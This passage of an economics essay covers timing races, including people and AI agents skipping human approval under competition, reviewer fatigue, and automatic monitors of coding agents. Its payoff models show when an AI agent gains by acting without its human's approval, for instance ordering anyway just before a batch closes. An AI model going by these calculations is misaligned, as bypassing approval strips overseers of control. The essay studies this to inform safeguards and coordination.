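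Uncertainty can even bring the first move forward. In *Networks, Options and Preemption*, Mason and Weeds (2000) considered technologies that become more useful when others adopt them, so the leader may gain from the follower's arrival. Uncertainty raises the value of both leading and following. If it raises the value of leading more, the two values become equal sooner, so the first investment comes earlier. The effect is small. In the 2009 paper's example, the first investment happens at a profit level less than 1% lower than it would be without uncertainty.

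### Waiting pays, but not for the last to move

*A Reverse War of Attrition* (September 2026) describes a game in which neither player wants to move first or last. Two shops hold stock that they bought before their supplier raised its prices, and each earns money by selling it at the old price. When one shop raises its price, its customers go to the other, which sells more but may run out and disappoint people. That shop's remaining stock makes waiting profitable but also limits how long it can wait. The authors suggest that an unused allocation of AI computing time could play the same role as the stock.

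Suppose each shop earns 1 a week while both wait, and the stock allows at most ten weeks of waiting. After one shop moves, the other earns 2 a week but immediately loses 4 for being last. If both move at the same time, a coin toss decides which bears the loss. The shops fix their dates in advance and keep them secret.

No pair of definite dates is an equilibrium:

- If one shop plans to move earlier than the other, it can wait a little longer, still be first, and earn more.
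- If both plan the same date, each has an even chance of losing 4. Moving a moment earlier avoids that risk at almost no cost.

In the only equilibrium where the shops use the same strategy, each picks a random date between weeks 7.2 and 10. If the loss for being last doubles from 4 to 8, the range starts at week 4.5 instead. Most of the delay therefore survives when waiting is profitable, but a larger loss for being last shortens it.

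This result assumes that the shops stick to their dates even after one has moved. If they could change their plans freely, a shop that had already suffered the loss might keep the old price longer, and the equilibrium could be different.

### Rewards for coming second

A rule can change payoffs that do not already favour waiting. The most direct rule makes the leader give part of its prize to the follower, as in Tan's prize-sharing. In the ten-hour example, leading is worth −2 + 0.7t and following is worth 1.

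| Leader pays follower | First action | Each agent expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Hour 4.3 | 1 |
| 1 | Hour 7.1 | 2 |
| 2 | Hour 10 | 3 |

If the leader pays the follower 2, the whole rent is preserved without any outside money. Each unit paid reduces the advantage of leading by two units, because the leader loses one and the follower gains one.

If the leader had to pay a larger amount, such as 3, following would be better than leading at every hour, and each agent would wait for the other to act. Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel (2014), in *Innovation and imitation incentives in dynamic duopoly*, found that competition between an innovator and an imitator is either a race or a war of attrition like this one. The industry earns the most when neither occurs. Free imitation also harms society, and unless consumers gain a lot from imitation, the best policy still allows some racing.

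Credit for researchers who come second also raises the follower payoff. In the earlier example from Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, a researcher with one rival published after 6 months, when the idea had reached 82% of its full value. If the researcher who came second received half of what their own idea was worth at that moment, both would wait 8 months and reach 93%. Whoever awards the credit must be able to tell independent work from a copy of the first paper, or researchers could get credit for copying.

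### Batch auctions

When news sets off a race among N equally fast traders, one tries to cancel an outdated offer while the other N − 1 try to accept it. If the exchange handles messages one at a time, the owner of the offer has only a 1 in N chance of cancelling it before someone accepts.

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders over a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Arriving first within an interval brings no advantage, so the leader payoff disappears and everyone gets the tie payoff. The owner of an outdated offer usually has time to cancel it, and the others have to compete on price. Speed matters only for news that arrives just before an interval closes. With intervals of a tenth of a second, a trader who is 10 millionths of a second faster than another has an advantage in one case out of 10,000.

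The best natural experiment is a change in the opposite direction, in Taiwan, where the stock exchange replaced auctions every five seconds with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared the 100 largest stocks with similar ones in South Korea, because the change came at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Losses to faster or better-informed traders rose substantially after the change, and so did the overall cost of trading. In the less heavily traded stocks, other costs fell by enough to cancel the increase. The effect on price accuracy was mixed.

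Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same event, reporting that the number of shares on offer more than doubled and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed. Citadel Securities is a large trading firm with a commercial interest in continuous markets. The comparison is also difficult because an auction has no standing best offer, so Indriawan and colleagues had to infer one from the orders that each auction left unfilled. Their study has the stronger design because it uses a comparison group, but it covers only one event, during a pandemic.

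Longer intervals are not always better. *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall when Taiwan shortened its interval from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. Neither change involved an interval as short as a tenth of a second.

Exchanges have little reason to try batch auctions. Indriawan and colleagues found that trading volume rose when Taiwan abandoned its auctions, and exchanges earn more when volume is higher. In 2021, the American operator Cboe got permission to hold auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them. Jagannathan found that one-minute auctions would make crashes much less severe, but noted that batch auctions have still not caught on.

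All these intervals are too short for a person to approve anything, but a seller of tickets or medicine could collect requests for longer, say ten minutes, and then draw a winner. Suppose one agent waits for its human, who replies after 4 minutes on average, and its rival skips approval. As before, the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 otherwise.

- An agent that also skips approval wins half the time, which is worth 2.
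- An agent that waits for approval gets its answer in time in 92% of cases, which makes waiting worth 3.2.
- An agent that waits until the last moment and then orders anyway if it has heard nothing gets 3.4.

Batching lets an agent that always waits for approval do better than one that skips it, as long as the interval is longer than about 3.4 minutes. Without batching, waiting gained nothing against a rival that acted immediately. Even with batching, an agent gains by acting without approval when the interval is about to close.

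### Approval in advance

A human can also approve a type of action before any particular opportunity appears, as Ben did when he allowed his agent to buy any seat under 80 dollars. The agent can then lead immediately and keep some of the benefit of a check. But the human no longer judges each case, so the agent could buy a ticket for the wrong date as long as it cost less than 80 dollars.

Suppose the limits stop half of the bad actions and none of the good ones. Acting within them is then worth 7 − 1.5 = 5.5, compared with 4 for acting unchecked and 7 for a human's decision on each case. If the human takes 4 minutes to reply, waiting is better than acting within the limits only against rivals that take more than 14.7 minutes on average to act. If the limits also stop more than 21% of the good actions, acting within them is worth less than acting unchecked, unless the agent can ask about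 the actions they stop.

Advance approval helps an agent compete against a fast rival, but it also makes that agent a fast rival to others. The table shows one agent's payoff when two agents compete for an opportunity whose value to one is independent of its value to the other. If both act at once, a draw decides who gets it, and an agent drops out if its limits rule out the action.

| | Rival acts within limits | Rival waits for its human |
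|---|---|---|
| Agent acts within limits | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Agent waits for its human | 1.05 | 4.55 |

Acting within limits is better for each agent whatever its rival does, so both do it and get 3.2 each, although they would each get 4.55 if both waited. The 3.2 is still more than the 2 they would each get with no approval at all. At this level of confidence, both agents waiting was an equilibrium when the only alternative was to act unchecked, but advance approval makes acting attractive enough that it no longer is.

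### A waiting period for everyone

A ban on acting before a certain time lets agents ask a human first without losing their place, because it makes moving first before then unprofitable. In the ten-hour example, a ban until hour 10 would let both agents finish their checks.

The rule must also specify who goes first, because collisions at hour 10 would otherwise cancel the ban's whole gain. With a fair draw, each agent's expected payoff is (5 + 1)/2 = 3 instead of 1.

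Even then, somebody has to make the agents wait for the draw. Leading is worth more than 3 from hour 7.1 onwards, so an agent that trusted its rival to wait would gain by acting early, and just before hour 10 it would gain 2. A penalty prevents this only if its size multiplied by the chance of being caught is at least 2, so an enforcer that detects half of all violations has to set the penalty at 4 or more. The remedy in the race to develop a dangerous technology also depends on detection.

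A promise is also not enough in the game of the two shops. *A Reverse War of Attrition* proves that no non-binding agreement on a common date can hold in that game, because each shop would move slightly earlier to avoid the risk of being last. A rule about ties can matter as much as a rule about dates, since the proof depends on the coin toss and would no longer apply if shops that moved together both escaped the loss.

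The waiting period also has to cover every competitor. If a third agent not bound by the rule joins the ten-hour example, it can act just before hour 10 and get almost 5, while the two agents that obey the rule get 1 each.

Late joint adoption doesn't need this enforcement. When Ash and Birch could gain at most 108.06 by leading, they only needed to agree on a date and respond quickly. A waiting period is therefore easiest to maintain when being first is worth little.

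### Faster answers from humans

A faster reply raises the chance that an agent can still use its approval, but it changes the agent's choice only if it makes waiting worth more than acting without approval. Against a rival that takes 2 minutes on average to act, the human must reply in less than 1.5 minutes on average, by the threshold derived earlier. Cutting the average reply time from 4 minutes to 2 raises the value of waiting from 2.3 to 3.5, but acting without approval is worth 4, so the agent should still not wait. At 1 minute, waiting is worth 4.7, so the agent should ask.

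This gain can disappear if answering quickly causes the human to make more mistakes. If a human who answers in 1 minute is right only 90% of the time, waiting is again worth 4, the same as not asking.

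## What do people do in timing games, in the laboratory and in science?

In theory, rivals who foresee a race act long before the best moment. Real people might not reason that far ahead, or they might trust each other more than the theory assumes. In laboratory games, players often wait much longer than predicted when both can earn more by waiting, but they act about as early as predicted when the loser gets nothing.

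### A growing pile of money

McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, had pairs of players take turns at a growing pile of money. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share, which ends the game and leaves the smaller share to the other, or passes. Each pass doubles both shares. These are the amounts in a version with four turns:

| Game ends when | First player gets | Second player gets |
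|---|---|---|
| First player takes on turn 1 | $0.40 | $0.10 |
| Second player takes on turn 2 | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| First player takes on turn 3 | $1.60 | $0.40 |
| Second player takes on turn 4 | $0.80 | $3.20 |
| Nobody takes | $6.40 | $1.60 |

On turn 4, the second player does better by taking $3.20 than by passing and getting $1.60. The first player can foresee this and should take on turn 3. The second player should therefore take on turn 2, and the first player should take 40 cents on turn 1. Across all versions of the experiment, the first player took on turn 1 in only 37 of 662 games.

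McKelvey and Palfrey argue that players pass because they think a few opponents may be altruists, who always pass. Players who pass get half as much as they would by taking if the opponent then takes, but can get four times as much if the opponent passes too. Passing is therefore better whenever the chance that the opponent will pass is more than 1 in 7.

Far fewer than 1 in 7 players need to be altruists, because selfish players gain by imitating them. Suppose that 1 player in 20 is an altruist:

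1. On turn 4, only altruists pass. A selfish first player is therefore willing to pass on turn 3 only if the second player is an altruist with a probability of at least 1 in 7.
2. On turn 2, selfish second players pass just often enough to keep this probability at 1 in 7. In total, 35% of second players pass, made up of the 5% who are altruists and another 30% who imitate them.
3. A 35% chance is well above 1 in 7, so every first player passes on turn 1.

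By the same calculation, everyone passes on turn 1 as long as slightly more than 2% of players are altruists. Selfish players have a similar reason to wait in Hendricks's model, where a small chance that a rival never goes first delays the race.

A second explanation, described on the teaching site EconPort, is that players make errors. Some try out different strategies, and others press the wrong key. Errors would also make passing more attractive to careful players, since they gain as much from an opponent who passes by mistake as from one who passes out of altruism.

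Players may become less patient with experience. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the game with players who faced a series of anonymous opponents over ten rounds. Play moved towards the predicted immediate ending somewhat faster than in the original experiment.

### Three investors and one prize

In the centipede game, a player who comes second still gets something. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010), in *Preemption Games: Theory and Experiment*, studied a harsher race in which only the first investor earns anything. Their 2008 working paper describes the design and results in detail.

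The players were 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, who earned about $20 on average. The value of an investment started at 50 and moved up or down by 3% five times a second, tending slightly upward. The investment could vanish at any moment. Each player had a private cost between 50 and 80, and the first to press the space bar earned the current value minus their own cost.

Players knew they had two rivals whose costs lay in the same range, but they did not know the exact costs. Until the round ended, they did not know whether a rival had invested. Each student played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in groups of three that changed every round, then 10 more alone.

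A player without rivals should wait until the value is 1.5 times the cost. In a second version, where the value rose more slowly but vanished less often, the player should wait until it is 1.8 times the cost. With n rivals, a player with cost C should invest at a value no higher than

(nC + 80) / (n + 1).

A player with a cost of 50 should therefore wait for 75 or 90 when alone, but for no more than 65 with one rival, 60 with two and 55 with five. Competition took all of Ash and Birch's profit, but it leaves some here because a player with a low cost knows that the rivals' costs are probably higher.

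| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median value at investment, alone | About 80 | About 87 |
| Median value at investment, two rivals | 66 to 67 | 66 to 67 |

The students invested much earlier when they had rivals, and the values were close to the equilibrium prediction. Also as predicted, the difference between the two versions mattered only when students played alone. The player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the races, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%.

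The students did not follow the theory in every detail. Under it, a player with a high cost should settle for a smaller profit than one with a low cost, but most students seemed to aim for about the same profit whatever their cost. In simulations, the best rule of this kind fell short of equilibrium play by less than one cent per round, so players had little reason to learn the more complicated strategy.

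Experience did not bring them closer to equilibrium either. At first, they aimed for a profit of 7 to 8 points, close to 7.5, the best fixed target against the rivals they faced. They then lowered their target by about 0.1 points per round in the first version and 0.2 in the second, so they ended up acting too early. Their average earnings still came close to the equilibrium level.

Competition could also lead students to invest earlier even after it ended. In the second version, the average value at which students invested when alone fell from 96 before the group rounds to 79 afterwards. In the first version, it stayed at about 80. Students in both versions had tended to invest too early before they ever met a rival, so impatience explains part of the early action, but it cannot explain why the same people invested so much earlier in groups.

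Differences in the payoffs may explain why people raced in one experiment and waited in the other, though the experiments differ in too many other ways to be certain. In the centipede game, a small chance that the opponent will pass makes waiting profitable. In the other experiment, an investor who waits gets nothing if either of two rivals acts first, and cannot see whether either has acted.

### What players see of each other

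The economists Markus Brunnermeier and John Morgan tested how information affects timing in what they call clock games. Each player receives a private signal at a random moment and then decides how long to wait before moving. Waiting raises the payoff, but the others may move first. As their theory predicts, players waited less when their signals arrived closer together. When players could see each other's moves, the others quickly followed once one player had moved.

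People can also follow the theory when patience is rewarded. In *War of Attrition*, Oprea, Wilson and Zillante (2010) ran 3,800 contests in which players acting as firms decided when to leave an overcrowded market. Players left at about the predicted times, and the less efficient firms tended to leave first.

In all these games, the prize changes while players wait, but they do not check anything. Leonid Tiokhin and Maxime Derex added checking in a 2019 experiment where players collected information before guessing the answer to a question. Players who could lose the reward to a faster competitor collected less information and made more mistakes.

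### Scientists who race to solve proteins

The closest evidence from outside laboratory games concerns biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They usually grow a protein into crystals, record how the crystals scatter X-rays, and build a model that fits the data. Spending longer on the crystals or the model gives a more accurate result, but another team may publish first.

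In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) start from the same trade-off as the theory of when to publish, and add that scientists choose which projects to enter. Important projects attract more teams, which gives each team more reason to hurry, so the most important work should be the most rushed.

They tested this on 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had previously added to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. This archive makes it possible to measure things that are hidden in most sciences:

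- **Potential.** Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite each structure, using only facts known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it comes from and the number of earlier papers about it. These predictions explain about 18% of the variation in citation rank.
- **Time taken.** They counted the time from the X-ray experiment to the day the team submitted its structure to the archive. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the longest step.
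- **Quality.** They combined three technical scores for the sharpness of the data, the fit of the model and the number of implausible angles in it. The archive calculates or checks these scores itself, so teams cannot inflate them.
- **Competition.** They counted a race when a second team had already submitted the same or a very similar protein before the first team's structure became public.

They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among ordinary laboratories, the high-potential proteins were about 60% more likely to be part of a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months (11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that difference would move a structure from the middle of the ranking to the bottom quarter.

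### Competition or difficulty?

Hill and Stein accounted for the size of each protein, since important proteins might be harder to solve, and the difference in quality shrank by only about a tenth. Most of it also remained when they compared projects led by the same scientist, so the main cause cannot be that careless scientists choose important proteins. The difference in time was less certain in that comparison.

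A better test uses scientists who have less reason to race. Structural-genomics groups receive public money to map as wide a range of proteins as possible, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If difficulty explained the lower quality of work on important proteins, quality should fall as steeply with a protein's potential in these groups as it does in other laboratories.

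Structural-genomics groups and ordinary laboratories did work of about the same quality on proteins of low potential. From low to high potential, quality fell by about 0.65 standard deviations in ordinary laboratories and 0.26 in the structural-genomics groups. Hill and Stein attribute the difference of about 0.4 to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

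The time taken supports the same conclusion. The structural-genomics groups spent almost two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while ordinary laboratories spent less time on the high-potential ones. If scientists hurried only because the world urgently needed the important structures, the structural-genomics groups should have hurried too.

Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, took about two months less and were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This comparison is weaker evidence because it assumes that competition is the only reason for the difference in quality. Human proteins were slightly simpler, if anything, but scientists might also publish them sooner because of their medical value.

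Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists about imaginary projects whose details were varied at random. Those who expected to publish in a top journal thought there was a 72% chance that another team was doing similar work, compared with 57% for those who expected a mid-ranking one. In a second question, Hill and Stein told some respondents that a rival was very likely and others that one was very unlikely.

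| | Rival unlikely (below 10%) | Rival likely (above 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish and submit | 17 months | 11 months |
| Score for planned checks | Baseline | 3.4% lower |

The respondents said they would cut the time by a third but give up few of their checks. The reduction was larger, at 5 to 10%, for the most demanding checks, such as repeating the main experiment. Respondents may not like to admit they would skip checks, so the true effect could be greater. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, the threat of a rival shortened the planned time in every field, including ecology, optics and social psychology.

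### What the hurry costs

Lower quality matters most when others want to build on the result. For example, chemists need a fairly precise structure of a protein to design a drug around it. About 35% of the ordinary laboratories' structures miss a common standard for the sharpness of the data, and about 45% miss one for how well the model fits the data.

Hill and Stein estimate that the most important protein structures start out more than half a standard deviation below the quality they would have had without racing. Later versions by other scientists close about three quarters of the gap, but the best version arrives about four years after the first on average.

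Replacing a poor structure with a better one is expensive because it usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on repeating structures since 1971, assuming a cost of about $120,000 per structure. With other assumptions about the price, the range is $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion. The highest figures count every repeated structure, including those that did not improve on the first, so the lower end is a better measure of what racing cost.

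Structural biologists once had an informal custom that when a team announced it had grown crystals of a protein, others usually left it to finish the structure. Several teams could compete to grow the crystals, an uncertain stage where extra attempts are useful, and the successful team could then do the slower work of building an accurate model without pressure to rush. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved proteins remained, and scientists now keep their projects secret.

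### What does second place cost a scientist?

The pressure to hurry depends on the gap between the leader and follower payoffs. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured this gap in 1,611 races from the same archive. They looked at teams that had already submitted a structure when a rival's version became public. These teams had nearly finished, so their losses came from being second rather than from giving up.

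The losing papers received 21% fewer citations than the winning ones and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal. The second team got 44% of the two papers' combined citations, whereas most models of scientific races assume it gets nothing. Teams from top universities won slightly more often, but Hill and Stein adjusted for such differences between winners and losers.

Reputation affects how the two teams share the credit. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it got 65% of their combined citations. When the little-known laboratory won, it got 46%, less than the 54% that went to the well-known laboratory for coming second. Each laboratory's share was still 11 percentage points higher when it came first.

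In the five years after a race, scientists on losing teams received about 20% fewer citations for their other work. The drop was 34% for newcomers and 16% for experienced scientists. A young researcher therefore has more reason to hurry than the results for a single paper suggest.

Even so, scientists expect much worse. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists what would happen to a paper that they had just submitted.

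| | Scientists' estimate | Measured in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Loss of citations after losing | 59% | 21% |

Multiplying the first and last rows gives the average loss from the threat of a rival. Scientists expect this loss to be about 16% of a paper's citations, but it is actually about 0.6%. Only 9% of the scientists contacted answered the survey, and those who worry most may have been more likely to reply. The archive figures also cover only the period after submission. A team that loses earlier may have to redesign its project, and such teams took 1.4 years longer to submit their work than those that lost late.

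"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025). Such fears can lead researchers to publish sooner even if no rival exists. In the earlier example of two researchers whose ideas take a year to mature, each would work for about 10 months before publishing if second place were worth 79% of first place, as the measured loss of citations implies. If they believed it was worth only 41%, they would publish after about seven and a half months. More accurate information about the follower payoff could therefore lead researchers to wait longer, even if the rewards stayed the same.

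## Do AI agents and AI developers give up waiting when rivals act first?

Scientists sometimes rush because they overestimate the threat from rivals. People who use AI agents also skip checks, but this seems to be mostly because they are tired of answering approval requests. Rivals are a more explicit concern for AI developers, whose leaders mention them when explaining why a pause is difficult.

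### How often do people skip approval?

Most of the measurements concern coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many of these agents ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, so their users face the same choice as Anna and Ben.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. The high approval rate could simply mean that most requests are harmless.

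Many users let the agent run commands without asking for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. By June 2026, half of command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval.

Users let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, so some may have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the agent as it works.

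Surveys suggest that the remaining approvals are often superficial. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approve at least one type of action without close review. The share was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions, as 61% of them often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

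For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. These figures rely on volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, so the true shares who skim or approve by default could be higher.

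### Tired reviewers or fast rivals?

These figures don't show that competition puts an end to waiting for approval. When a coding agent asks to change a file on its user's computer, no rival can change that file first. Waiting slows the agent, but it can still make the change once the user approves.

If fatigue is the cause, people should become less careful as requests pile up, even without a rival. Competition should instead make them less careful when a rival is close, even on the first request of the day. Anthropic tested something close to the first prediction. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

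Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers faced no rivals, so habit and fatigue alone are enough to make approval almost useless. However, they were not working on their own projects and may have cared less about damage than real users would.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Interviewees explained that the requests had become familiar or too numerous to read. One said that having to click every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

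Time pressure also played a part. One interviewee said that with three hours to deliver work, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. Competition between companies may cause such deadlines, but the study did not measure this.

The only direct link to rivalry is a weak correlation found by Wu and colleagues. Developers who felt more pressure to keep up with others were somewhat more likely to approve code they did not fully understand (correlation 0.21), but differences in one ranking account for only about 4% of the differences in the other. Developers who found approval requests and other interruptions mentally demanding were also somewhat more likely to approve such code (correlation 0.22). Both results concern the code that agents produce, not the actions they ask permission to take.

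Warnings about danger don't seem to help much. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who know the risks may watch the agent's work instead, but the survey doesn't show whether they do.

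*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) offers an explanation that does not involve rivals. An overseer has to follow the agent's plan, its tools and its earlier steps while also doing their own work. The more the agent does, the less practice the overseer gets at the task, and the harder mistakes become to notice. The paper adds that if developers train agents on users' approvals, hasty approvals will reward proposals that are easy to approve without scrutiny.

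Their paper argues a position and presents no new data. Its remedies include planting errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention, and ending productivity targets that penalize careful review. Ending those targets would matter if employers set them to keep up with competitors.

### A model in which careful users fall behind

People can check an AI system's work when it matters or accept it with little scrutiny. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats this choice as a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone does the latter, although all would be better off checking. Careful users eventually give up checking because they fall behind the majority, which Hila calls delegation lock-in.

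In Hila's formula, the payoff from delegating is the quality of the work divided by the effort it takes, plus a bonus that grows with the number of people who delegate. Quality falls when many people delegate, because unchecked errors spread and people lose the ability to judge results.

Suppose the same formula applies to people who check. Let delegated work take 2 units of effort and have a quality of 8, falling steadily to 6 if everyone delegates. Checked work takes 3 units of effort and has a quality of 12. Working the same way as everyone else adds 3.

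| Share of people who delegate | Delegating is worth | Checking is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 7 |
| 60% | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 100% | 6 | 4 |

With these made-up numbers, checking is better as long as fewer than 60% delegate. This is a coordination problem like the cyber crisis, not a prisoner's dilemma, because checking is the best choice when most others check too. Once a group had settled on checking, it would need no enforcement, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would need permanent audits or penalties.

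Hila assumes the payoffs instead of measuring them. The model shows how competition could erode approval but provides no evidence that this has happened. Hila also describes an outcome in which a lasting minority still checks.

### What a tired reviewer does to the race

Fatigue and competition can reinforce each other. In the earlier approval example, acting at once was worth 4, and waiting for a human who stopped every bad action was worth 7. If the human approves every good action but stops only some of the bad ones, waiting is worth less, so the rival must be slower for waiting to be justified. The table applies the testers' results to a human who replies in 4 minutes on average.

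| Bad actions stopped | Value of waiting without a rival | Waiting pays if the rival takes more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7 | 5.3 minutes |
| 17% | 4.5 | 31 minutes |
| 13.6% | 4.4 | 39 minutes |
| 5% | 4.15 | 107 minutes |

An agent whose reviewer has answered 50 requests therefore has good reason to skip approval against any rival that usually acts within an hour and 45 minutes. Competition would then remove a check that had already lost most of its value because of the reviewer's fatigue.

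Since August 2026, Anthropic has made automatic review the default on several of its plans. In this "auto mode", a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the agent's working environment. In the experiment, it stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. These included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped 6 that it had allowed. Its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

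If such a check stopped 89% of bad actions and no good ones, waiting for it would be worth 6.7 in the approval example. If it took five seconds on average, waiting would be the better choice against any rival that needed more than 7.5 seconds to act. Waiting for a fast automatic check can therefore still be worthwhile when rivals act too quickly to make waiting for a human check worthwhile.

But an agent in auto mode no longer waits for a human, so its rivals face another agent that skips approval. The automatic check also lacks some of the human's knowledge. It might stop Anna's agent from sending her card details to a stranger, but it probably couldn't account for her being away on the night of the concert.

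Standing rules have a similar weakness. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than either human approval of each action or review by an AI model.

Anthropic sells the product it evaluated. In flagged sessions from real use, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so some of this difference may come from the kinds of work they did. The same caution applies to its finding that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. If auto mode does cause that increase, companies have a competitive reason to abandon manual approval.

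### Language models in a centipede game

Experiments with language models can remove fatigue from the comparison, since models don't tire of requests. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in two versions of the centipede game.

Two players take turns at a pot that starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn. A player who takes the pot gets 75% of it, and the other gets the rest. If neither player takes it in six turns, they get nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other.

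Passing becomes riskier as the game goes on because the pot grows by a fixed amount instead of doubling. The last column lists the minimum probability that the opponent will pass for a player to do better by passing now and taking on its next turn than by taking now.

| Turn | Player who takes gets | Other player gets | Passing pays if the opponent's chance of passing exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 10 | 14% |
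| 2 | 60 | 20 | 33% |
| 3 | 90 | 30 | 45% |
| 4 | 120 | 40 | 54% |

Saponara and colleagues described each turn to a model instead of having models play against each other. They recorded the probability that the model would answer "take" or "pass", without letting it reason first, and compared the answers with the choices of 326 people.

Three models, GPT-5.4-Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, almost always took the money on most turns. GPT-5.1 always passed in the version with equal shares at the end. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always took the money from turn 3 onwards. In general, behaviour depended more on the model than on the version of the game.

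The models' behaviour also changed when the researchers told each one to act like a person who cared about others to a certain degree, based on scores measured in the human players. Models given more generous profiles passed more often. On average, the instructions reduced the gap between the models' choices and people's by 25% in the version that ends with nothing and 36% in the other. Even so, in the version that ends with nothing, tossing a coin imitated people better than six of the eight models did.

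An agent's patience can therefore change with an update or a sentence in its instructions, so it is risky to rely on a rival's record of waiting. The results are weaker evidence of how well the models reason about rivals, because the models had to answer immediately and three of them failed most attempts at a test of whether they understood the rules.

None of the models had a human to ask for approval. There appears to be no published experiment that pits an agent that must wait for approval against one that doesn't have to. The centipede game would be hard to use for this, because players take turns and neither can act while the other waits for an answer.

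### Developers that promise to pause

An AI developer that promises to pause until its safeguards are ready gives up a chance to act first. If its rivals make no such promise, this is unilateral deference, although the developer is waiting for evidence of safety rather than one person's approval.

In January 2026, an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote both answers, infer that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same.

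Those answers fit both a stag hunt like the cyber crisis, where believable promises would be enough, and a prisoner's dilemma, where enforcement would be needed. A developer in either game would want its rivals to pause, so we can't tell from public answers to a hypothetical question which game the companies are in.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A preemption model would predict this if coming second were much worse than leading. But a company could also drop such commitments because it decided the danger was smaller, or because it thought pausing alone would not reduce it. The last reason resembles Tan's argument about a rival that will deploy anyway.

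Critics see the decision as part of the race. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organized a statement objecting that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while competing to build it first, and the organizers cited the February decision.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Some developers keep a safeguard but reserve the right to relax it. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment.

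Unlike preemption, OpenAI's clause applies only after a rival has released its system. Ash adopts early because Birch might otherwise do so. In the cyber crisis, an agent that could respond quickly needed much less trust in its rival to keep waiting. A clause like this could therefore help a developer keep its safeguards until another developer abandons theirs.

Such a clause also makes a developer's safeguards depend on its least careful rival. Suppose a developer has four competitors, and each has an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system without safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 34%. If several developers have similar clauses, one release could allow them all to relax their safeguards.

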